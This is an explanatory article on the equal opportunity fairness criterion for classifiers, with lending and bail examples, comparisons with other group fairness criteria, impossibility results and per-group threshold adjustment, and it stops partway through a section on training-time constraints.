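# Equal opportunity in classifiers: equal true positive rates, and whether similar representations for similar people bring them closer

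## What does equal opportunity require of a classifier?

Equal opportunity is a fairness criterion for classifiers, the statistical models that banks, employers, universities and courts use to sort people into categories such as accepted or rejected, and high or low risk. A classifier meets the criterion when it accepts qualified people at the same rate in every group. If a bank's model approves 80% of the men who would repay a loan, it must also approve 80% of the women who would repay. The criterion does not constrain the model's decisions about people who would default.

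Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity to fix problems with an older criterion, demographic parity, which requires only that groups have equal acceptance rates. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, count both among the four most widely used ways of comparing groups.

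### Outcomes, decisions and scores

In lending, for example, each applicant has data X (income, credit history, other debts) and belongs to a group A, such as a sex or a race. The model uses X to make a decision Ŷ, where Ŷ = 1 means accept and Ŷ = 0 means reject. Each applicant also has a true outcome Y, which is 1 if they repay and 0 if they default. "Qualified" means only that Y = 1 and implies nothing else about merit.

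Nobody knows Y when the decision is made. Developers fit the model to past cases whose outcome is already recorded, and anyone who checks the model for fairness uses such cases too, so in practice Y is whatever the record contains. How the record defines the outcome therefore affects who counts as qualified. Hardt and colleagues used a 2003 sample of about 300,000 American credit scores, in which a person counted as a defaulter after failing to pay a debt on any one account for at least 90 days during the following 18 to 24 months. Under that definition, someone who fell behind on a store card but never missed a mortgage payment is unqualified. At a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans, about 18% of people default on at least one account, while the chance of default on an individual new loan is closer to 2%. About 82% of these borrowers would therefore count as qualified under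 the first definition, compared with about 98% if Y recorded only default on the new loan.

A classifier usually computes a score R from the data, a single number that rises with the estimated chance that Y = 1, and accepts everyone with R above a threshold t. FICO credit scores, for instance, run from 300 to 850. Lowering t admits more qualified people but also more unqualified ones. *Classification*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains why this design is so common. If the score is the true probability of Y = 1 given the data, the rule with the lowest expected loss is generally a threshold on that score. The threshold is one half if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, and higher if wrongly accepting someone is worse. Even this best possible score leads to mistakes, because two applicants with identical data can turn out differently.

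### Two groups of applicants

Crossing the true outcome with the decision gives four cells, which statisticians call a confusion table. Suppose that 1,000 people apply from group A and 1,000 from group B. In group A 500 are qualified, in group B 200, so the groups' base rates (the share of each that is qualified) are 50% and 20%. One classifier handles all 2,000 applications, with these results:

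| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and accepted (true positives) | 400 | 120 |
| Qualified and rejected (false negatives) | 100 | 80 |
| Unqualified and accepted (false positives) | 50 | 80 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives) | 450 | 720 |

In the table, positive means qualified or accepted, but papers on credit often use the opposite labels. When the task is to spot likely defaulters, default is the "positive" class, and a false positive is a good borrower turned away. *Classification* lists this reversal as a frequent source of confusion.

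The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the classifier accepts. Equal opportunity requires this rate to be the same in both groups. With A = 0 for members of group A and A = 1 for members of group B, and with the bar standing for "given that", the condition is

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1).

Where there are more than two groups, the rate has to be the same in all of them. Real classifiers rarely hit exact equality, so the useful quantity is the distance from it. The equal opportunity gap, or "the gap" for short, is the absolute difference between the two sides:

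gap = | Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) |.

In the example, the true positive rate is 400/500 = 80% for group A and 120/200 = 60% for group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. The classifier therefore rejects 20% of qualified borrowers in group A and twice that share, 40%, in group B. Each group's true positive and false negative rates add up to one, so equal true positive rates also mean equal false negative rates. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) uses the same formula for the gap and explains it as the difference in acceptance rates between the groups after everyone unqualified is removed from the data.

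Measuring the gap takes only the counts in the table. Hardt and colleagues call such a test oblivious because it depends only on the joint distribution of Y, Ŷ and A, not on the features in X or how the model works. An auditor can therefore test a proprietary score without seeing how it is computed. The auditor sorts people by group even if the developer left group out of the model's inputs, and a gap may still appear because other features can act as proxies for group. Only the top two rows of the table enter the calculation, so the bank could accept every unqualified applicant from group A and none from group B, and the gap would still be 20 points.

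Estimates from real data also have sampling error, which Hardt and colleagues set aside by treating the joint distribution as known. If the 200 qualified people in group B are a random sample from a larger population, the 95% confidence interval around their 60% rate extends about 7 points either way. A measured gap of two or three points between groups of this size could be noise.

A classifier can have a gap of zero and still be bad. A bank that accepts everybody meets the criterion, with a true positive rate of 100% in both groups, and so does a bank that accepts nobody, with a rate of 0% in both. In the example, the gap would close if the classifier accepted 40 more qualified people in group B or 100 fewer qualified people in group A.

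The gap in true positive rates depends on both the score and the threshold, so it can change when the threshold changes. It is zero at every shared threshold only if the score has the same distribution among the qualified members of both groups. If the distributions differ, a developer can equalize the rates by setting a separate threshold for each group.

### The same numbers under other criteria

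The example looks quite different depending on which rate one compares.

| | Group A | Group B | Criterion that requires equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants accepted | 45% | 20% | Demographic parity |
| Share of the qualified accepted (true positive rate) | 80% | 60% | Equal opportunity |
| Share of the unqualified accepted (false positive rate) | 10% | 10% | Equalized odds, with the row above |
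| Share of the accepted who are qualified (precision) | 89% | 60% | Predictive parity |

Demographic parity compares acceptance rates over whole groups and ignores the true outcome Y: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). The example classifier fails it because the two groups' acceptance rates differ by 25 points. Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues defined before equal opportunity, is the stricter of the two. It requires the decision to be independent of group given the true outcome, which for a yes-or-no decision means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. They then relaxed it for cases where one outcome is the advantaged one, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion, and required only equal acceptance rates among people who achieve that outcome, which are the true positive rates. The example classifier has equal false positive rates but unequal true positive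 rates, so it fails both criteria.

Precision is the share of accepted people who are in fact qualified, here 400 of 450 in group A and 120 of 200 in group B. If these are loans, 11% of the accepted borrowers in group A default and 40% of those in group B, even though the classifier accepts 10% of unqualified people in both groups. The default rates differ because group B has 800 unqualified people to group A's 500, so 80 are accepted rather than 50, and group B also has fewer good borrowers among those accepted.

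Suppose the bank now approves 40 more good borrowers in group B and changes nothing else. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, so the classifier satisfies both equal opportunity and equalized odds. Because the groups' base rates differ, their acceptance rates still differ, at 45% for group A and 24% for group B, as does precision, at 89% and 67%.

Overall accuracy would have been a poor guide to equal opportunity here. The original classifier decides correctly for 85% of group A and 84% of group B. Group B's accuracy is high because the bank correctly rejected 720 applicants, even though it also turned away 80 good borrowers.

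### Why a perfect predictor passes

A perfect classifier, with Ŷ = Y for everyone, would accept all 500 qualified people in group A, all 200 in group B, and nobody else. Its true positive rate would be 100% in both groups, so the gap would be zero. This holds whatever numbers are in the table, because a perfect classifier's error rates are zero in every group and, as *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) puts it, "trivially equal".

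A perfect predictor fails demographic parity here because it accepts 50% of group A and 20% of group B. This 30-point gap is wider than the flawed classifier's 25-point gap. To accept 35% of each group, a bank with perfect foresight would have to refuse 150 people in group A who would repay and lend to 150 in group B who would default. Demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor whenever base rates differ, which is one of the two reasons Hardt and colleagues rejected that criterion. "Perfect" means that the predictions always match the recorded outcomes, so the argument depends on how accurate those records are.

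A good but imperfect classifier can still come close to equal opportunity. If a model misses at most 5% of the qualified people in each group, both true positive rates lie between 95% and 100%, so the gap between them cannot exceed 5 points. In this sense, the criterion becomes easier to meet as prediction improves, provided it improves for both groups. A model that found 90% of the good borrowers in group A and still 60% of those in group B would make fewer mistakes than the original but have a gap of 30 points.

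### Representations, and the claim about them

Many models first turn a person's data into a representation, a vector of numbers usually written Z. A second, downstream model then computes a score from Z instead of the original data. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) uses this arrangement, in which one representation can serve several prediction tasks. A developer can also try to control the distances between people's vectors. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (2021), for example, describes a way to train the first model so that similar people get nearby vectors. If the downstream score changes only a little over short distances, those people receive nearly the same score.

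Such training aims at individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar outcomes. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) made this principle precise by assuming a similarity metric, a rule for how far apart two people are for a given task. The claim examined here is that a model that gives similar people similar representations also tends to have a smaller gap in true positive rates between groups. If qualified applicants from group B land close to qualified applicants from group A, the two sets should get similar scores and pass the threshold at similar rates. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, reported well-balanced error rates on simulated admissions data from a method whose training objective did not directly include group fairness. They attributed the balance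 to the learned representation, which placed equally deserving people from both groups close together.

If giving similar people similar representations brings true positive rates closer, a developer might be able to narrow the gap between groups without data on race or sex, because individual fairness in its basic form requires no record of anyone's group (*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, 2025). But according to the same survey, enforcing individual fairness alone could worsen disparities between groups.

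Equal opportunity compares the acceptance rates of qualified people across groups, while individual fairness compares how a model treats pairs of similar people. A model can treat every similar pair alike and still accept qualified members of two groups at different rates, if the qualified members of one group differ enough overall from those of the other.

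## Why equalize these rates, and what are the objections?

Hardt and colleagues favor the criterion partly because a perfect predictor meets it and better prediction makes it easier to meet. Their more distinctive argument is that the bank should bear the burden of poor prediction, because the bank can improve its predictions.

### Who pays for poor prediction

Suppose a bank only maximizes profit and knows little about a small group of applicants. Its model gives most of them middling scores, so few pass the threshold, and the good borrowers among them go without loans. The bank loses some business, but it may still not collect better data on the group, because the data may cost more than that business is worth.

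Equal opportunity requires the bank to accept good borrowers in that group at the same rate as everywhere else. With a weak score, it can do so only by lowering the group's threshold and accepting more defaulters. In the applicant example, raising group B's true positive rate from 60% to 80% means accepting 40 more good borrowers. If the current score can't distinguish them from 120 future defaulters, the bank has to accept those applicants too and bear the losses, which gives it a reason to pay for data that would separate the two. Equalized odds strengthens this incentive. It requires both error rates to match across groups, so the bank's decisions for every group can be only as accurate as those for the group it predicts worst, however small that group is.

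Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, deny that a gap in these rates is a sign of poor data. They modeled the risk of arrest for a violent offense among defendants in Broward County, Florida. In this example, defendants who would not reoffend are the qualified people, and acceptance means release before trial. (Their paper treats reoffending as the positive class, so equal "false positive rates" there amount to equal opportunity here.) The model ranked defendants about equally well in both races, with a 0.76 chance of placing a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender among black defendants and a 0.75 chance among white defendants. Yet a single threshold would detain a far larger share of the black defendants who would not reoffend than of the white defendants who would not. Corbett-Davies and Goel then showed that a developer can close this gap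 by making the predictions worse. They deliberately blurred the black defendants' scores by pooling low-risk and high-risk people and giving everyone in a pool its average score. The two races' rates became equal when the 0.76 for black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance.

A bank that wants to limit its own losses has no reason to blur its score to equalize these rates. Hardt and colleagues proved that setting a threshold for each group on the best possible score gives the lowest loss of any classifier satisfying equal opportunity, so blurring that score never gives a lower loss than adjusting the thresholds. A developer has an incentive to blur the score if they only need to pass an audit, or if the law forbids them to set thresholds by group. The Broward figures show that the gap between groups' rates can be large even when the data predict equally well for both.

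### Calibration and equal precision

The best-known dispute over these rates also comes from Broward County. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score that judges use to estimate the risk of rearrest. It found that among defendants with no new arrest, 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had a higher-risk label (Long 2020, *Fairness in machine learning*). In the terms used here, the true positive rates were 55.1% and 76.5%, a gap of 21 points. The score's makers replied that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that among defendants with the same score, about the same share of black and white defendants went on to a new arrest.

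Both sides had their figures right, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that almost no score could have met both sides' standards. They required calibration within each group, so that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 have Y = 1. They also required qualified people to have the same average score in both groups, and unqualified people to have the same average score in both groups. For a score, these two conditions correspond to equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, and they can hold approximately only if one of those is approximately true.

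The proof takes a few lines, in a version that Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give. Call the average score of the qualified m₁ and that of the unqualified m₀, the same in both groups. A group with base rate p then has an average score of p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀, and calibration makes that average equal to p. Subtracting group B's equation from group A's leaves

p_A − p_B = (p_A − p_B)(m₁ − m₀).

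If the base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every qualified person scores 1 and every unqualified person 0.

For yes-or-no decisions, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that ties precision to the error rates:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate.

This is why precision in the applicant example stayed at 89% for group A and 67% for group B once both groups had a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. The factor p/(1 − p) is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so the ratio (1 − precision)/precision must be 0.125 in group A and 0.5 in group B. Given those rates, no change to the model's design can make precision equal in the two groups.

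Both theorems, however, are about equalized odds. Equal opportunity doesn't constrain the false positive rate, so it can hold alongside equal precision or calibration even when base rates differ. If the bank accepted 160 good borrowers and only 20 defaulters from group B, the true positive rate would still be 80% and precision would be 89%, as in group A, but the false positive rate in group B would have to be 2.5% instead of 10%. A calibrated score has to meet a similar requirement. If the qualified average 0.80 in both groups, the unqualified must average 0.20 in group A and 0.05 in group B, so the score has to separate good from bad borrowers better in the group with fewer good ones. In the credit data that Hardt and colleagues studied, scores were most accurate for the white majority. The conflict therefore usually does arise in practice. With a calibrated score and one threshold for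 everyone, the group with the lower base rate tends to have the lower true positive rate.

How much this matters depends on how valuable calibration is, and calibration by itself is a weak guarantee. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores people only by zip code. If black and white applicants from the same zip code default equally often, the scores are calibrated, and the bank can use them to refuse nearly every black applicant who lives where defaults are common. This is close to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighborhood. Comparing true positive rates would reveal the problem, because the bank refuses almost all creditworthy people in those areas.

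Matsui Smola and Smola prove that adding more criteria does not solve the problem either. Their proof covers criteria that compare the average of some function of people's data between groups. Demographic parity, for example, uses a function that equals 1 for people the model accepts and 0 for the rest, and equal opportunity makes the same comparison among the qualified only. Each criterion measures the difference between the groups' data along one direction, so a finite list always leaves other directions unmeasured. If the groups' data differ at all, a model that satisfies every criterion on the list therefore violates some other criterion of this kind, even when base rates are equal.

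When base rates differ, they also show that a score cannot meet any two of the three traditional requirements unless it is useless or perfect. The requirements are demographic parity at every threshold, equalized odds at every threshold, and a given score meaning the same thing in every group, usually in the form of calibration. For a single decision, they show that the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most the sum of the gap in acceptance rates and the larger gap in error rates, divided by the difference in base rates. In the example with equal error rates, acceptance rates differ by 21 points and base rates by 30, so the limit is 0.21/0.30, or 70 points. The classifier's true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 10%, so it is exactly at the limit. Narrowing the gap in acceptance rates while keeping error rates equal across groups would make its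 decisions less informative.

### When the record is wrong about who is qualified

All of this assumes that Y is accurate. But COMPAS predicts arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this label bias and see no easy fix, though developers can choose outcomes less prone to it, such as arrests for violent offenses.

Some outcomes are never observed. A bank, for example, doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. A decision can also change the outcome. *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) therefore proposes comparing people by their potential outcomes, meaning what would happen to them under each decision. In one of its examples, judges detain 60% of the people with observed outcome Y = 1 in one group and 50% in the other, so error rates based on observed outcomes are unequal,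 but the decisions still satisfy the criterion based on potential outcomes.

How much wrong labels distort the measured gap depends on whose labels are wrong. Suppose 100 people in group B repaid their debts but are recorded as defaulters, so the group has 300 good borrowers, not 200. If the errors were spread randomly among good borrowers, the original classifier accepts 60 of these 100, its true positive rate in group B is still 60%, and the measured gap of 20 points is correct. But if the errors fell mostly on people with little credit history, whom the classifier tends to reject, it might accept only 20 of the 100. Its true positive rate is then 140/300, or 47%, and the real gap is 33 points.

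Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, found that when errors are random in this way, an equal opportunity constraint can lead a learning algorithm to the classifier it would have found with good labels. In their model, the data on group A are sound, but some of group B's qualified people are missing from the training data or are mislabeled.

Suppose the best classifier would accept 90 people in group B, 60 of them qualified and 30 not. If only a third of the qualified people reach the training data, it contains 20 qualified people and 30 unqualified ones, and the algorithm makes the fewest mistakes on that data by rejecting all of them. Under an equal opportunity constraint, rejecting all of group B would mean rejecting all of group A as well, where the data are accurate and doing so would add many mistakes. The best classifier still satisfies the constraint on the biased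 data, because randomly removing qualified people does not change the share of them that it accepts. With these numbers, Blum and Stangl's condition for recovering the best classifier holds as long as group B is less than three quarters of the population. More generally, if group B is at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier errs on fewer than a third of people, recovery works for any amount of missing or mislabeled data short of total loss.

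Equalized odds and demographic parity do worse here. Equalized odds fails when good borrowers are wrongly recorded as defaulters, because accepting them counts as a false positive. The right classifier then appears to have a higher false positive rate in group B, and the constraint rules it out. Demographic parity fails even when the only fault is that some people are missing from the data. If half of each group is qualified, prediction is perfect, and half of group B's qualified people are missing, the right classifier accepts a third of the group B people in the data and half of those from group A.

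The assumptions are strong. The best classifier must accept the same share of each group and err equally often in both, with errors spread evenly over people. True base rates are therefore equal, and the conflict with calibration never arises. Blum and Stangl defend the assumption of equal base rates for some alleged crimes, where arrest rates differ greatly between groups that offend at similar rates. The bias must also be unrelated to people's features, and the data must be unlimited.

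Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, relax some of these assumptions. They show that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and they allow the best classifier's error rate to vary from person to person. They also extend the recovery result to arbitrary data, provided that the best classifier available already satisfies equal opportunity and is robust. The constraint can therefore recover a fair classifier from biased data only if the best classifier was fair to begin with.

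Errors in the other direction, which count some defaulters as qualified, distort the measurement more because the measured true positive rate becomes a blend of the real true and false positive rates. Suppose the real true positive rate is 80% and the real false positive rate is 10% in both groups, but a quarter of the group B borrowers labeled good actually defaulted. The measured true positive rate for group B is then 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 10% = 62.5%, so the classifier appears to have a gap of 17.5 points when it has none.

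### One standard, different rates

Suppose instead that the labels are right and the bank knows each applicant's exact chance of repaying. In group A, 500 applicants have a 90% chance and 500 have a 10% chance. In group B, 200 have a 90% chance and 800 have a 10% chance. The bank accepts everyone with a 90% chance and nobody with a 10% chance. In group A it accepts 450 of the 500 people who would repay, a true positive rate of 90%. In group B it accepts 180 of the 260 who would repay, a rate of 69%.

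The gap is 21 points, although the bank applied the same standard to everybody. More of group B's good borrowers are among the applicants with a 10% chance of repaying, where the bank cannot tell them from the many who will default. To close the gap, the bank could raise group B's rate by accepting 540 of those 800 applicants, 486 of whom would default, or lower group A's rate by refusing about 115 people who have a 90% chance of repaying.

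Corbett-Davies and Goel's main objection is what economists call the problem of infra-marginality. For them, fairness depends on the margin, that is, on whether people with the same risk face the same cut-off. A true positive rate averages over everyone on the accepting side of the cut-off, so it also depends on how risk is distributed within the group. A group can have a low rate because it faces a stricter cut-off, or merely because fewer of its members are low-risk.

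In the Broward data, 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offense. Suppose society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which makes 25% risk the right cut-off. Equalizing the rates of needless detention with the least overall harm would then take a cut-off of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants, whose rate must fall. (Corbett-Davies and Goel print the two figures the other way round, but their conclusion that white defendants would face too strict a standard fits only this assignment.) Courts would detain some white defendants whose risk is below 25% and release some black defendants whose risk is above it. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that both communities end up worse off if most victims of violence belong to the offender's own community.

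A group's error rate can also improve without the group being better off. According to the counts Long gives for ProPublica's figure, 805 of 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest (45%) were labeled high-risk. In an example adapted from Corbett-Davies and Goel, prosecutors could begin to pursue minor drug cases and bring in 500 more black defendants. If all 500 were labeled low-risk and released, and none reoffended, the rate would fall to 35%, although nobody would be better off and 500 more people would have a criminal case.

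The objection is strongest when the risk estimates can't be improved, but they usually can be, and a group's risk distribution depends on which features the developer collected. If the bank found a feature that identified the 80 good borrowers among group B's 800 weak applicants, the distribution would change and the gap would shrink. The zip-code bank also applies one cut-off to everyone. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) supports the view that accuracy matters to both sides. It measures how far a classifier departs from a single cut-off on true risk, and proves that, on well-behaved data and within a margin, more accurate classifiers depart less. With perfect prediction, the two standards agree because every true risk is 0 or 1.

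### Is an unequal error rate unfair at all?

Some philosophers go further and deny that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves. Brian Hedden argued this in 2021 with an imaginary case that *People are not coins* (2022) summarizes. Everyone holds a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and a predictor uses that label as the person's risk score. This seems fair to everyone. But if the people are split between two rooms with different mixes of coins, ten of the eleven group criteria that Hedden examined can fail, even if the average label is the same in both rooms. Only calibration still holds, and Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness.

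Hedden's argument is sound for coins, because a coin's label gives all the information there is about its next toss. But a borrower's 10% score summarizes only what the bank happened to collect, and another bank with better records might give the same person a score of 60%. So although Hedden's case shows that a gap need not be unfair, it cannot show that the gaps in real lending or bail data are fair.

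Long reaches a similar conclusion with a grading example. A teacher marks papers from two discussion sections. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, while section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. In both sections, 20% of the Bs the teacher gives should have been As. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 in section 2, of which 4 are wrong. If the students who deserve an A count as qualified, 90% of the qualified students in section 1 get an A, compared with 60% in section 2.

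Filbert, one of the four wronged students in section 2, complains that his section put him at greater risk. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to prefer section 1, since a B there was just as likely to be a mistake. If the teacher had marked section 1 more harshly, so that 25% of its Bs were wrong, Filbert ought to prefer section 2, even though 40% of deserving students would still miss their A in section 2, against 15% in section 1. Long's principle is that a difference in rates justifies complaint only if it gives members of one group a reason to prefer being in the other.

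The main question is which risk counts as Filbert's. Given his B, the chance of a mistake is 20% in both sections, but if he deserved an A, the chance of not getting it is 10% in one section and 40% in the other. If his paper would get the same grade in either section, moving him would change nothing, so Long's choice seems right. But if the same marking standard produces such different results for deserving students, the deserving papers in section 2 must look weaker to the teacher, perhaps because the rubric doesn't capture their strengths. Long allows for this complaint about the rubric, accepting that a calibrated procedure can be needlessly inaccurate or can favor one group at another's expense.

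Long also suggests that equal opportunity is appealing because it resembles the result of a fair lottery. Suppose an organizer knows that 50 men and 100 women are all suitable for a trip with only 120 places. A fair lottery gives each person the same one-in-five chance of missing out, so the share of suitable people left behind is equal, on average, for men and women. Equal opportunity requires the same equality when nobody knows who is suitable. A lender cannot hold a lottery among people who will repay, because it does not know who they are. It can only choose cut-offs, and equal rates generally require different cut-offs for different groups. Long would allow this when mistakes do more harm to one group than to another, and notes that a high rate of needless detention can itself damage a community. In Long's view, the harm justifies the adjustment, and equal rates have no value in themselves.

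### Two worlds with the same numbers

Hardt and colleagues raised one of the most precise objections to their own criterion. They constructed two hypothetical scenarios that differ in what causes the score, but no test that uses only the score, the group and the outcome can distinguish them.

In both worlds, a person's group A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and Y is +1 for people who repay and −1 for people who default. In the +1 group 88% of people repay, compared with 12% in the −1 group. In the first world the bank also sees X2, a feature such as past financial activity, which follows a normal distribution with mean Y and variance 1 and is related to group only through Y. The most accurate score is A + X2, which adds a point for people in the +1 group and subtracts a point for people in the −1 group. The bank accepts everyone whose score is above 0.

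Among people who repay, X2 has mean 1, so the score has mean 2 in the group with A = +1 and mean 0 in the group with A = −1. The chance of scoring above 0 is 97.7% in the first group and 50% in the second. If the bank drops A and uses X2 alone, the mean score is 1 in both groups.

| Share accepted | A = +1 | A = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who repay, score A + X2 | 97.7% | 50% |
| Of those who repay, score X2 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
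| Of those who default, score A + X2 | 50% | 2.3% |
| Of those who default, score X2 | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Dropping A closes a gap of almost 48 points and lowers accuracy from 92% to 84%. Most people would consider the original score a form of profiling and welcome the change.

In the second world the bank sees only X3, a person's wealth. Wealth alone determines the chance of repayment, and group matters only because one group is richer. The most accurate score is wealth itself. Hardt and colleagues chose the distribution of wealth so that every number in the table stays the same.

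In the first world, before the bank looks at X2, the odds that a person repays are e^(2A) to 1. Seeing X2 multiplies those odds by e^(2·X2), which gives e^(2(A + X2)). The odds therefore depend only on the sum A + X2, so once the bank knows the sum, knowing the group doesn't improve its prediction. In the second world, wealth (X3) has the same distribution in each group as that sum, and the odds of repayment are e^(2·X3). Group, score and outcome then occur together in the same proportions as in the first world, but the score now measures wealth and contains no bonus for group.

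Equalizing the rates in this second world means using X3 − A, which subtracts a point for members of the richer group and adds a point for members of the poorer one. The bank then refuses someone in the richer group with wealth 0.5, who has a 73% chance of repaying, and accepts someone in the poorer group with wealth −0.5, who has a 27% chance. Hardt and colleagues compare this to affirmative action. They defend it by arguing that uncertainty makes the score more closely tied to group than the outcome is, and that the lender should bear the cost of that uncertainty.

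Calibration doesn't distinguish the two worlds either. At any value of the best score, members of both groups repay equally often, whether the score is wealth or includes a bonus for group, so the profiling score also passes a calibration test. Even a full table of X1 (a stand-in for group, such as the language spoken at home), X2 and X3 would not show which world produced the data, because X3 could be the sum of the other two. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a gap as a reason to investigate, but they don't take it as proof of unfairness or take its absence as proof of fairness. To tell the two worlds apart, an investigator has to know what the features measure and what causes what.

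## How can the gap be closed directly, and at what cost?

A developer can close the gap without changing the model by setting a separate threshold for each group. Hardt and colleagues proposed this method together with the criterion. It needs only the joint statistics of score, group and recorded outcome, so a bank can use it on scores bought from another company, whose model it cannot retrain. The main alternative is to change how the model is trained, usually by adding a penalty that grows with the gap.

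### A threshold for each group

The method starts from the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots a score's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. At a very high threshold, the bank accepts nobody and both rates are zero. Both rise as the threshold falls, until the bank accepts everybody and both reach 100%. The better the score separates qualified from unqualified people, the more steeply the curve climbs at the start.

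Equal opportunity requires the two groups to have the same true positive rate, so the developer picks a rate and uses each group's curve to find the threshold that produces it. The developer then adds up the loss from the resulting mistakes, repeats this for other rates, and keeps the thresholds with the lowest total.

Suppose that in the applicant example the bank earns one unit on each repaid loan and loses one on each default, and that its score allows these choices:

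| Common true positive rate | Group A: repaid / defaulted | Group B: repaid / defaulted | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 300 / 20 | 120 / 80 | 320 |
| 70% | 350 / 30 | 140 / 120 | 340 |
| 80% | 400 / 50 | 160 / 200 | 310 |

The bank earned 390 with the original classifier, which had true positive rates of 80% for group A and 60% for group B. The most profitable of the three common rates is 70%, which costs the bank 13% of its profit. Group B's threshold falls and 20 more of its good borrowers get loans, but group A's threshold rises and 50 of its good borrowers lose theirs. Equal opportunity permits this. To close the gap without lowering either group's rate, the bank would have to choose 80% and earn 310.

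Hardt and colleagues show that the cost is a convex function of the common true positive rate, so it falls to a lowest point and then rises. The developer can therefore find the lowest point by ternary search, without trying every rate. The search compares the cost at two rates, discards the end of the range next to the rate with the higher cost, and repeats.

One fixed threshold per group is enough if the score is fine-grained enough for each group's curve to reach every true positive rate. If the developer has only yes-or-no decisions, some applicants must be chosen at random. To raise group B's true positive rate from 60% to 80%, the bank could accept a random half of the group's rejected applicants, which would add 40 good borrowers and 360 defaulters. Lowering the group's threshold on the score in the table would also add 40 good borrowers, but only 120 defaulters.

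Equalized odds usually requires a lottery even when the score is fine-grained, because the groups must have the same false positive rate as well as the same true positive rate. At a true positive rate of 70%, the false positive rate is 6% in group A and 15% in group B. ROC curves for two groups often meet only at the ends, where the bank accepts nobody or everybody. Since the bank cannot improve its score for group B by moving a threshold, it has to make worse decisions about group A. It accepts everyone in group A above a high cut-off, refuses everyone below a low one, and draws lots for those in between, so that 15% of the group's unqualified applicants are accepted. Profit falls to 295, the most that equalized odds allows at any of the three rates.

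The lottery is unnecessary if the two curves coincide, as they do in the example of the two worlds. There, the same point on the curve lies at scores two units apart, so thresholds two units apart satisfy equalized odds exactly.

The proof that adjusted thresholds give the lowest loss under equal opportunity assumes the best possible score. Real scores are less accurate, but a second theorem limits the loss this adds. The limit depends on the difference between the share of people who pass on the real score and the share who would pass on the best one, measured separately for the qualified and unqualified members of each group. If no mistake has a loss above 1, adjusting the real score instead of the best one raises the average loss by at most 2√2 (about 2.8) times the largest such difference at any threshold. A difference of two percentage points therefore raises it by at most 0.057.

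The theorem compares the result with the best classifier that satisfies the criterion, but that classifier may itself be poor if the data contain little information about who is qualified. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend collecting better features and more data first, and adjusting thresholds only once that is no longer possible.

### What the criteria cost a lender

Hardt and colleagues calculated how much profit a lender would lose under each criterion, using the 2003 credit data, which contain 301,536 TransUnion scores for Asian, black, Hispanic and white borrowers. They assumed that the lender profits from anyone with more than an 82% chance of avoiding default, so one defaulter cancels the profit on 82/18, or about 4.6, borrowers who repay. The lender earns the most when it sets each group's threshold with no fairness constraint.

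| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

A single threshold costs the lender almost nothing, but under it black borrowers who would repay are much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Demographic parity reverses that disadvantage. In every group, the equal opportunity threshold falls between the most profitable one and the one that demographic parity requires.

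Equal opportunity costs 7.2% of profit, less than a quarter of the cost of demographic parity and a little over a third of the cost of equalized odds. It costs less than equalized odds because the lender can still use the score's greater accuracy for white borrowers to avoid lending to those who would default. Under equalized odds the lender is also more cautious, so good borrowers in every group find it slightly harder to get a loan.

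The ranking is more informative than the exact percentages. The outcome measured is default on any account. Hardt and colleagues chose this over default on the new loan because it made the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds easier to see. A lender with a different break-even point would also lose a different share of its profit.

### Changing the training instead

Constrained learning sets a maximum gap and looks for the most accurate model within it. One common version, exponentiated gradient, solves a series of ordinary training problems with different weights on the examples. Penalty methods minimize a sum instead:

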